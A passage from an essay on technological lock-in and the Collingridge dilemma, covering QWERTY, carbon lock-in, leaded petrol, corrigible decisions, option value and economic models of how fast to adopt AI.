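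David tried to show that this was the wrong outcome by pointing to the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently found that typists who switched to it became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If so, almost every employer of typists was wasting money by not retraining them.

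Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They later described the flaws in the Navy study in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 who had further training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. By itself, averaging the first four tests cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one.

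These flaws discredit the ten-day figure but do not show that the two layouts are equally fast. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) notes that three studies Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cited found Dvorak faster by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these results. Kay answers that in ordinary competition even a slightly better layout should normally win, so Dvorak's failure suggests that something blocked it.

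Both positions can be right, because a real advantage may be too small to justify switching. If retraining takes 83 hours, as it did for the Navy's Dvorak group, a typist who becomes 5 per cent faster needs about 1,700 hours of typing to recover the time. That is roughly a year of full-time work, or several years for someone who types for an hour a day. A beginner has nothing to unlearn and could gain from the start, but in the typewriter era would have struggled to find an employer with a Dvorak machine. Software can now change a keyboard's layout, which largely removes that obstacle, but most people still use QWERTY.

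More recent work also challenges the idea that QWERTY won by accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a test of how often each layout would make neighbouring typebars rise one after the other, which could jam them. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, this would happen 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY was an excellent solution to the problem Sholes faced, and Galbraith and Kay doubt that it should be the standard example of a locked-in inferior technology. Jamming stopped being a problem long ago, so QWERTY is still good evidence that a technology can outlast the reason for its design, but not that this causes large losses.

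### Harmless and remediable lock-in

In their later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations in which an early choice limits later ones. Lock-in is harmless if the chosen technology is as good as the alternatives. It is regrettable if the technology turns out to be worse but nobody could have known this at the time. It is remediable if people pass up an option they know is better and worth the full cost of reaching, whether at the time of the original choice or now. Only remediable lock-in counts as a market failure, and they had found no convincing case of it.

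A better newcomer can overcome a head start, as VHS did against Betamax. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In 1977 VHS machines arrived there that could record for four hours, against two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1983 Betamax had only 12 per cent of the world market. But VHS had a fairly easy task because most households had not yet bought a recorder. It could win by attracting new buyers, without having to persuade many people to replace a machine they already owned.

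Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of remediable lock-in is demanding because it includes the cost of organising a switch. If millions of users would gain from moving together, but coordinating the move would cost more than it is worth to them, the lock-in is not remediable. This is a sensible warning to governments, which have to pay such costs too. But it would be circular to infer from a technology's survival that switching must have cost too much. That conclusion needs a separate estimate of the cost, such as the one the Japanese government had for unifying the country's two electrical frequencies.

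Regrettable lock-in matters at least as much as remediable lock-in to the question of when to steer a technology. A society can discover a serious harm after its cause has become harder to remove, even if nobody acted foolishly. Liebowitz and Margolis would not call that outcome inefficient, given what people knew, but a society that could easily have kept its choices open would still have reason to wish it had.

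### Carbon lock-in

When governments help to build a technology, markets only partly explain why it becomes hard to change. In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies have become locked into fossil fuels because technologies and the institutions that govern them developed together. Unruh called this combination a techno-institutional complex, which can hold back carbon-saving technologies even when they appear to have environmental and economic advantages.

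Electricity planning shows how companies and governments can reinforce each other. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they assume strong growth in demand and approve more large power stations of the existing type. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast and justifies the next round of building. Investment in efficiency or in smaller, decentralised sources looks riskier than it is, because planners treat failing to meet forecast demand as the worst possible error.

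Demand from data centres may now be strengthening carbon lock-in. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) reports that utilities facing sudden increases in demand often run their coal and gas plants harder and postpone closing them. It also cites an International Energy Agency projection that renewables will meet about half of the growth in data centres' electricity use. New demand can therefore pay for clean power stations while also extending the life of coal and gas plants.

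All six sources of rigidity can be present in such a system, so a measure aimed at one of them may achieve little. A carbon tax raises the running cost of old power stations, which reduces the protection that sunk investment gives them. But it does not retrain their workers or change planning rules that favour large plants, and lobbying may keep the tax too low to matter. In Arthur's model, the government stands outside the market and can reverse lock-in if it spends enough, whereas in Unruh's account the government's own institutions must also change.

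## The Collingridge dilemma of control

Rigidity would matter less if people could tell at the start which technologies they would later want to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge explained why they usually cannot. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must both know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. They can rarely do both at once. Early on, they know too little about the social consequences to justify control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

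### The car in 1908

Collingridge's main example is the car. According to Croy's (1996) summary in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the trouble with lead in petrol, the demand for oil or the effects on social life. By the time Collingridge wrote, anyone could see these effects, but changing the car had become very difficult. He called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

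People in 1908 did know about one harm from cars, dust. Hansard (1908) records that in July a member of the House of Lords said it would be easy to speak of the "terrible scourge" that motor traffic inflicted on people in roadside cottages. A Royal Commission had already suggested altering the cars, treating the roads and regulating speed as remedies. Hansard also records that in the Commons that month, Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle capable of more than 15 miles an hour on level ground.

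Cox's question supports Collingridge's view that the car could still be changed, since no government today would consider such a limit. But the dust problem gave little indication of the harms that came later. Better road surfaces would not have reduced the photochemical smog that car exhaust produces in sunlight, a process Arie Haagen-Smit discovered in Los Angeles only in the 1950s. A ban on fast cars might have reduced smog by making cars less useful, but nobody in 1908 could have cited smog as a reason for it.

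Early control was also harder than the example implies. Some heavy lorries with hard tyres already faced a limit of 5 miles an hour on certain roads. Cunnane writes in *Royal conclusions* that the limit was tolerable only because the authorities rarely enforced it.

### Croy's formal version

Collingridge called the problem a dilemma but never set it out as a formal argument. Croy does this in two ways. The more useful version concerns the methods people might use to control a technology:

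1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to the consequences as they appear.
2. If they predict, the attempt fails because predictions are unreliable.
3. If they react, the attempt fails because the technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt fails either way.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three are open to doubt.

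Premise 1 leaves out the possibility of doing some of each. A government can act on a partial forecast, watch what happens and then adjust its policy before the technology becomes very rigid. Croy calls this slipping between the horns. He argues that knowledge comes by degrees, and that for many technologies, if not most, people can reliably predict some things but not others. His example is the electric car in 1990. Nobody could foresee every consequence of its adoption, but people could predict far more than they could about the petrol car in 1908. Croy also complains that Collingridge gives no guidance on when a technology counts as new.

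Collingridge's defence of premise 2 depends on the difference between risk and ignorance. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and choose the option with the best expected result, whereas under ignorance the list is incomplete. Collingridge thought that people make early decisions about technology under ignorance, so calculating probabilities more carefully would not solve the problem. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to escape the dilemma through better forecasting methods alone.

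But an incomplete list may still include the outcome that matters. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson points out that a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. A new industrial process may burn fuel and discharge substances that chemists already understand, so they can predict the effects of those substances without knowing how society will use the product. Parson argues that most of the major successes in environmental, health and safety regulation since the 1970s dealt with harms of this kind. The difficult cases involved a mechanism of harm that nobody had yet identified, as with smog, or harms that depended on how people chose to use the technology.

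Premise 3 is a stronger claim than Collingridge needed, because an expensive and slow attempt at control can still succeed. Parson observes that industrial countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. He also cites estimates that respiratory illness due to coal-fired electricity killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after regulators had tightened controls. Late control worked here, although many people died before it took effect.

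Parson also argues that a technology's age does not determine how well it can be controlled. Engineers cannot fully calculate the risks of a nuclear power station or an airliner, but relatively few organisations run them, nearly everyone accepts the need for strict safety rules, and designers can add several layers of protection. Control can therefore remain strong for decades in an established industry. Collingridge, by contrast, regarded nuclear power as one of the clearest examples of his dilemma. The two judgments partly concern different things, since a country may run its reactors safely and still find them very expensive to replace.

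If premises 2 and 3 describe tendencies rather than certainties, the conclusion is only that early control will often be badly aimed and late control will often be expensive. Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, and much of his book recommends decisions that people can correct cheaply. Whether there is a good time to act in between depends on how quickly people learn and how quickly the technology becomes hard to change.

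### A race between learning and entrenchment

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the share of the relevant facts that people know after *t* years is

share known = 1 − e^(−t/5)

where e is about 2.718. The share starts at zero and reaches 18 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after five and 86 per cent after ten. If a government needs to know 60 per cent of the facts before it can aim a change well, it must wait 4.6 years (−5 × ln 0.4).

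Suppose also that changing the technology costs 1 unit at the start and that the cost doubles every two years:

cost of change = 2^(t/2)

If society is willing to pay 4 units, change becomes unaffordable after 4 years, about seven months before the government knows enough, so there is no window for steering. If people learn faster (3 instead of 5 in the first formula), they know enough after 2.7 years, leaving a window until year 4. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

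| Assumption | Enough known after | Unaffordable after | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.6 years | 4 years | None |
| Faster learning (3 in place of 5) | 2.7 years | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Cost doubles every three years | 4.6 years | 6 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 per cent of the facts is enough | 3.5 years | 4 years | 0.5 years |
| Society will pay 8 units | 4.6 years | 6 years | 1.4 years |

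Collingridge's dilemma holds for a particular technology only if the technology becomes entrenched faster than people learn about its effects. Slowing both processes equally does not help. If both take twice as long, people know enough after 9.2 years, but change becomes too expensive after 8. Delay creates a window for control only if it slows entrenchment more than learning. A trial in one town might do this, because people everywhere could learn from it while only that town came to depend on the technology.

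How much a government needs to know before it acts is partly a political choice. If it insists on 90 per cent of the facts, it must wait 11.5 years, by which time change costs 54 units. The cost that society will accept can also rise as people learn more. Proof that a product kills thousands of people may persuade voters to accept a cost they would have rejected earlier, which is one reason late control sometimes succeeds.

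The smooth learning curve is the least realistic part of the example. Knowledge can increase suddenly, as it did when Haagen-Smit explained smog. Nobody can measure the share of relevant facts known without knowing the total. A government could be inside a window without realising it, or could think it knew enough when it had missed the most important harm.

### Assumptions about time, knowledge and power

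Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. They argue that changes in science and innovation have made all three hard to justify.

The dilemma depends on the assumption that a technology moves from an early stage to a late one, roughly from research to product to market. Collingridge never said exactly where one stage ends and the next begins. The United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 in 1910, so 1908 was early compared with 1980 but not compared with 1900. Development can also return to earlier stages. Car makers kept doing research long after cars reached the market, and each new component had its own early stage. A mature system can therefore contain parts that are still easy to change.

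The assumption about knowledge is that people need facts, above all predictions of consequences, before they can control a technology. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much scientific research now has a practical purpose from the beginning, so people can debate its aims before any product exists. Such debate is useful when the aim itself is objectionable, as it might be with a new weapon, but it helps much less with side effects. Hardly anyone would have objected to the aim of putting lead in petrol, which was to get more work out of each gallon.

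The Collingridge dilemma assumes that someone outside a technology, usually a government, controls it much as an engineer adjusts a machine. Liebert and Schmidt prefer to think that many people shape a technology, including its researchers. On this view, more people can influence the technology, but there is no guarantee that any of them can stop it.

Ron Johnston in 1984 and Asle Kiran in 2012 made a related objection, that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge's reply to Johnston that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". The reply is convincing on the control horn, because entrenchment is largely social. It arises because other companies, users and laws depend on a technology. Both horns remain if one applies the dilemma to a whole sociotechnical system.

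The objection is more damaging to the idea of an outside controller. Kiran wants people from several disciplines to work out what a technology is for while developers are still building it, so that control does not have to come before or after development. The developers often know most about the technology, but they may also have the most to lose from a discovery that it is harmful. The difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early therefore depends on who does the research and whom the government believes, as well as on how much is known.

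### Early warnings about leaded petrol

Collingridge listed lead in petrol among the effects that nobody could have predicted in 1908. He was right, because researchers at General Motors discovered the additive, tetraethyl lead, only in 1921. But the main decision was whether to sell it, and several scientists warned of the danger before it was in general use.

The additive prevents "knock", very rapid burning that limits how far an engine can compress its fuel, and so how efficient it can be. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Late in 1924 workers who handled the concentrated additive at a New Jersey refinery died, and Time's *Science: Tetraethyl Lead* noted that exhaust from the diluted fuel might be a hazard to "the entire public". By January 1925 New York City's Board of Health had banned the sale of leaded petrol, as the New Zealand Times' *Petrol Madness* (1925) reported. The manufacturer,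 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, then suspended sales voluntarily.

On 20 May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on the additive, and the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) record the arguments on both sides. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson estimated that a person breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in a busy street over ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead. The air there contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and engines burning leaded petrol would emit up to 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide. Henderson cited another scientist's estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

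Alice Hamilton, professor of industrial medicine at Harvard, added that lead is a slow, cumulative poison whose symptoms doctors do not easily recognise. A good employer could control conditions inside a factory, but she asked how anyone could control "the whole country". She urged chemists to find a substitute.

Defenders of leaded petrol also had evidence. E. R. Hayhurst of the Ohio health department presented reports on health conditions in the state, and Henderson objected that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise a mild case of poisoning. Hayhurst answered that the cities' own health staff, not ordinary doctors, had made the inquiries. In Cincinnati they had visited every filling station and found no employee who knew of any illness from leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati scientist who worked with the company, said that people who had experimented with the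 additive excreted no more lead than people with no known industrial exposure, so the amounts were not particularly important. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University objected that lead was not normally found, since it was present in the urine of only 20 per cent of more than 500 men whose work exposed them to it.

Kehoe promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed it was an actual hazard, but he said such a useful product should not be thrown away "on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard, who represented the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said only proof should stop it. This rule made early action against a slow poison almost impossible, because proving harm to the public would take years of exposure. In terms of the two curves, Howard wanted the government to know far more than 60 per cent of the facts before it acted.

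The delegates then argued about whether sales should remain suspended while a committee investigated. Francis Patterson, a Pennsylvania official, asked where the clinical data would come from if nobody made or sold the product. His question raised the prediction horn of the dilemma 55 years before Collingridge described it. Henderson and the public health expert Haven Emerson answered that researchers could supply the fuel to selected garages without reopening general sale. Their plan would have produced evidence about garage workers fairly quickly, but it could not have shown what decades of exhaust would do to a whole population.

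Collingridge assumed that a technology is easy to control early on, but in 1925 no federal law allowed the Public Health Service to ban tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities had that power. Sales resumed, and governments did not phase out the additive until decades later.

Evidence also suggests that the company and its backers limited what others could learn. Henderson told the conference that he had letters from as early as March 1922 asking him to investigate the additive. He and other specialists had agreed on condition that they could work freely, and he said the company then dropped the matter. A company representative replied that it had asked the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University for studies. General Motors also insisted that no other additive would work, while public health scientists said there were alternatives. Charles Kettering,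 the company's president, told the conference that alcohols and certain other fuels could withstand high compression without knocking, although ordinary petrol, which made up most of the supply, could not. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, public archives held virtually no original documents on the dispute until 1991.

Kehoe later became the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings in the 1930s determined the mistaken limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling report that the domination of a field by a few experts became known as the "Kehoe problem". Collingridge knew the case well and in 1984 co-wrote an article on expert advice about lead. He would probably answer the objection that people ignored early warnings by saying that warnings are not enough, since experts will disagree about them and the best-funded side may prevail.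 This is reasonable, but it changes the dilemma. The scientists of 1925 could not have predicted the full damage, but they knew enough to justify a longer suspension and independent research. Better forecasting would have made less difference than a lower standard of proof and researchers who did not depend on the company.

### When a technology changes people's values

The original dilemma assumes that people will recognise harm when they see it. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, consider a moral version in which they might not. When people develop a technology, they can judge it by their existing values but do not know its consequences. By the time they do, using the technology may have changed those values.

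The speed of cars may be an example. In 1908 an MP could propose banning any car capable of more than 15 miles an hour, and today most people would find that absurd. Opinions have changed partly because the facts have, since cars on sealed roads raise much less dust. But people have also grown used to fast traffic and arranged their lives around it, so they may now regard as normal some dangers and restrictions that their great-grandparents would have resented. It is hard to say which generation is the better judge, because the later one has more experience of cars, but cars have also shaped what it expects from a street.

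This creates a problem that neither faster learning nor cheaper change would solve. In the numerical example, a government that knew every relevant fact and could afford a change might still leave the technology alone because voters no longer regarded its effects as harmful. Their approval would be weak evidence that the early critics had been wrong, because the technology might have helped to produce that approval. It would be stronger evidence if voters could point to something the critics did not know, such as a danger that never materialised, and had not merely become used to the effects.

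Kudina and Verbeek studied this process through online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera and display. They examined how people gave new meanings to privacy when they considered a device that could record others in everyday situations. They aimed to observe "morality in the making", and claim only a modest ability to anticipate where it will lead. The method can reveal a change in values while people are still free to reject a product. But people who join online discussions are not typical of the public. Most people had also never worn the device or spent much time with someone who did, so their views might have changed again if it had become common.

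## Making decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge responded to the dilemma by advising people to rely less on prediction and to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct once they found problems. Genus and Stirling note that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect much of this advice.

### What makes a decision corrigible

A decision is corrigible, in Collingridge's sense, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can put right quickly and at little expense. (AI safety researchers use "corrigibility" for something else, an AI system's acceptance of correction by people.) Four quantities determine how corrigible a decision is:

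- the cost of monitoring, which is what people spend on looking for mistakes
- the cost of error, which is what a mistake costs while it stands, compared with the right choice
- the cost of the remedy, which Collingridge called the control cost
- the response time, which is how long people take to discover the mistake and put it right.

If a mistake does steady damage, these combine roughly as follows:

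cost of a mistake = monitoring + (yearly loss × response time) + remedy

Suppose a town overestimates demand for a new transport route and loses £1 million a year on it. If it used buses, it might notice the mistake within a year and move them elsewhere for £200,000, so the mistake would cost £1.2 million plus the cost of monitoring demand. If it built a tram line, it might take five years to give up and then spend £20 million removing the tracks, for a total of £25 million. The tram could still be the better choice if the town were confident in its forecast, because a full tram may carry each passenger more cheaply than a bus.

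Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, which he considered equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He accepted that this usually costs money.

Collingridge's advice draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by exposing theories to tests that could refute them. Collingridge argued that nobody can fully justify a decision about a new technology in advance, so people should choose one whose faults will show. He also drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small changes that the affected groups negotiate among themselves. Collingridge wanted those groups to share power, each with a veto, and thought governments should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. But vetoes can also prevent corrections, as happened when London's local authorities blocked the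 reform of electricity supply.

### Signs of inflexibility

Even without knowing what harm a technology will do, people can partly judge how easy the technology will be to correct. Collingridge looked for four signs of inflexibility: a long lead time, large units, high capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

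Nuclear power, the subject of Collingridge's book *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), has all four. A station takes many years to build, so its owner commits most of the money long before learning whether anyone needs the electricity. Because each station is large, a country builds relatively few and has fewer chances to learn from one before ordering the next. Stations also need facilities such as uranium enrichment plants, which have few other uses.

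The higher a project's capital cost, the more of the investment is sunk. Suppose a nuclear power station and a gas-fired power station each cost 100 a year. The nuclear station spends 80 on construction and 20 on fuel and operation, while the gas station spends 30 and 70. If demand collapses and both close, the gas station's owner saves 70 a year and the nuclear station's owner saves only 20. Collingridge therefore recommended options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how expensive a remedy would be.

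After examining nuclear programmes in Britain, the United States and France, Collingridge concluded that technologies as inflexible as nuclear power do not deserve to be developed. He wanted to end research on the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, because he thought it even less flexible than existing reactors. This conclusion is too strong if it rests on inflexibility alone. Large units can be cheaper to run, and a country that is fairly sure it will need the electricity may reasonably accept some rigidity in return for lower running costs. Governments may also have chosen nuclear power partly because it was large and easy to control centrally. If so, pointing out its inflexibility would not have changed their minds.

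The hedging circle, in which power planners build for a high forecast and consumers then use the extra supply, makes forecasting mistakes harder to discover. Suppose demand would reach 100 units without new power stations, but planners forecast 120 and build enough to meet it. Cheap and plentiful electricity then raises consumption to 118. The forecast looks only 2 units too high instead of 20, so the planners have no reason to change their methods. Companies that build data centres ahead of demand for AI could create a similar circle.

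Long lead times help keep the circle going. If a power station takes ten years to build, underestimating demand could mean years of shortages, so planners prefer to build too much. If they could add power sources within a year, they could wait for better evidence of demand.

Genus and Stirling see a tension between Collingridge's approach of taking small steps and the rapid, wide-ranging changes that climate change may require, although they add that many small changes can together have a radical effect. A technology made of small units can also spread quickly. Thousands of households can install solar panels in the same month, and a fault in one household's panels does not commit the other households to anything.

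A more serious limitation of the four signs is that they mainly concern how hard a decision is to reverse. Even a decision that is easy to reverse can't be corrected if nobody finds out that it was wrong. Leaded petrol had few of the signs in 1925, when its manufacturer suspended sales within months of the first deaths, yet it stayed in use for decades because its harm to the public was so hard to detect.

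### Croy's objections

Croy agrees that corrigibility is valuable but argues that Collingridge's approach still requires prediction. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor the pollution, or how much damage it would do before people acted. A developer told to choose the most corrigible design would not know which one that was. Croy adds that no developer can spend everything on finding and correcting errors, so someone has to decide how much to spend.

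Keeping options open runs into a similar difficulty. Every decision closes some options and opens others. A town that builds a tram line can no longer move the route cheaply, but it can build dense housing along it. The number of options left is practically infinite, so it makes no sense to choose whatever leaves the most. A decision should be judged by how many good options it leaves, but people cannot tell which options are good without some idea of the future.

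Croy also points out that mistakes may be rare or trivial. Knowing that something will go wrong does not justify an expensive precaution, just as knowing that we will occasionally lose a pen does not justify insuring one. Flexibility may also slow down urgent work, such as the search for a cure for AIDS.

Collingridge partly answered this by arguing that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This works for some comparisons. An engineer can say, without predicting demand, that a power station will take ten years to build, or that buses can change route and trams cannot. But such comparisons show only which system is more flexible. To decide how much more to pay for the more flexible one, people need at least a rough idea of how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost.

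Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. When people know very little about a technology, they should develop several versions and make sure some are corrigible. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the most promising. This avoids paying to make every version flexible, but it works only if the corrigible versions receive enough money and users to remain real alternatives.

### The value of keeping an option open

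Economists have a method for working out what flexibility is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year, studied decisions that people cannot undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version about a piece of land. An owner who develops it now cannot restore it later. An owner who preserves it can decide again after learning more about the benefits of each choice. Option value is what this chance to learn is worth to someone who has kept the choice open:

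option value = expected value of choosing after learning − value of the choice that looks best on average today

It is never negative, because someone who receives new information can always ignore it.

In an invented example, full use of a new technology yields a benefit of 10 now. There is a 70 per cent chance that the technology later proves harmless and yields another 20, and a 30 per cent chance that it proves harmful and causes a loss of 60 unless people withdraw it.

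| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully, with no way back | 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 | 6 |
| Wait, if study alone reveals the truth | 0.7 × 20 | 14 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the truth | No adoption now or later | 0 |
| Adopt fully, and withdraw for 15 if harmful | 10 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 15 | 19.5 |
| Try at a tenth of the scale, and withdraw for 1.5 if harmful | 1 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 1.5 | 14.55 |

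If people can learn the truth only by using the technology, waiting is worth nothing. Those who wait learn nothing and still face an average loss of 4 from adopting later (14 − 18), so they never adopt. Even if study could reveal the truth, an analyst who used only averages would value waiting at 0 and wrongly recommend irreversible adoption because it is worth 6. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain benefits with averages.

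The value of waiting can be measured in two ways here. Arrow and Fisher's option value is 14, the difference between the value of waiting with and without the chance to learn. But people who wait also give up irreversible adoption, worth 6, so the right to postpone the decision is worth only 8 to them. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent, which is correct only if people would have waited anyway. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. A government considering a delay should use the smaller figure, because it accounts for what people give up by waiting as well as what they learn.

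The example also partly answers Croy. If people can learn only from use, making full adoption reversible raises its value from 6 to 19.5, so it is worth paying up to 13.5 for a design they can withdraw. They do not need to know the exact cost of withdrawal in advance, because reversible adoption is better than waiting for a study as long as withdrawal costs less than about 33. An estimate of 15 could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the choice. They also do not need to know the exact probability of harm. If withdrawal costs 15, reversible adoption is better than waiting whenever that probability is below two in three.

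Croy is still right that some prediction is necessary, since all these figures depend on knowing roughly how bad the harm could be. The example also assumes that withdrawal prevents the whole loss of 60. That might be reasonable for a faulty product that a company can recall, but it would be wrong for a pollutant that poisons people for years before anyone notices.

The trial's value depends on how much it reveals. The figure of 14.55 is correct only if a trial at a tenth of the scale always reveals whether the harm is real. Suppose it detects a real harm only 10 per cent of the time. A trial with no sign of harm would then reduce the probability of harm only from 30 to 28 per cent, and full irreversible adoption would still lose money on average. The trial would have to detect a real harm at least 22 per cent of the time for a good result to justify going further.

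### How fast to adopt AI

Economists have applied this reasoning to the pace of AI adoption and reached opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

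Nobody in the model knows at first whether a disaster will occur, but each year without one makes people more confident that none will. If the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and any disaster would take 20 years on average to occur, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

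Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which an old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. A disaster costs between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt a better technology more slowly, but only when the damage it could do would exceed its benefits. They assume more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth raises the possible loss as well as the benefit. Rapid growth also places most of the benefit far in the future, where a short delay makes little difference to it. In sectors where the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

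The 40- and 60-year figures are less informative than they look, partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume the two technologies start at equal quality, so waiting loses nothing at first. With the values they use, no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years at the lower growth rate, or about nine at the higher one. Adoption should come earlier if the new technology is already much better than the old one. They also say the correct values are hugely uncertain.

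Their argument about companies depends less on the exact figures. A company that bears only part of the damage it causes will adopt a technology too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, might be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct this if regulators knew how much damage to expect in that sector. If they didn't, they could bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

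The economist Joshua Gans changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that people learn about harm as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals harm. His model has two periods, and the probability of detecting a real harm in the first equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period. A planner is optimistic if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, and pessimistic otherwise.

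| | People learn only from use | People learn from study |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. A planner who can't learn whether it is harmful should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below one in three. If full use in the first period reveals the truth and adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt at any probability below one in two, because the planner can stop using a harmful technology before it causes a second loss.

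If adoption is irreversible, the planner should often start with partial adoption. At a 25 per cent probability of harm, a planner who could not learn would adopt fully, but one who learns from use should start at 75 per cent adoption. At a 35 per cent probability of harm, a planner who could not learn would not adopt at all, but one who learns from use should start at about 46 per cent adoption. These starting levels are high because Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm rises only in proportion to use.

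The example with a loss of 60 shows the disagreement. Suppose that withdrawal proves impossible half the time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration. Full adoption is then worth 12.75. Waiting is worth 14 if study can reveal the truth, but 0 if only use can. A tenth-scale trial that reveals the truth is worth almost 13.9, so it is nearly as good as waiting in the first case and the best choice in the second. Someone who does not know whether study alone can reveal a harm therefore has a good reason to start with a small trial, provided that it is informative.

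Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. They defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many potential misuses before a technology is widespread. The two models therefore differ mainly on a factual question, how much people learn about a harm from early use, and the answer may vary from one harm to another.

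### How much use it takes to learn

Environmental economists had the same dispute in the 1980s. A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting changes if people must develop a resource to learn about it. Fisher and Hanemann agreed in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), but thought this situation was less common than it seemed. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the Californian coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann proposed asking in each case whether only development can provide the information and, if so, how much development it takes.

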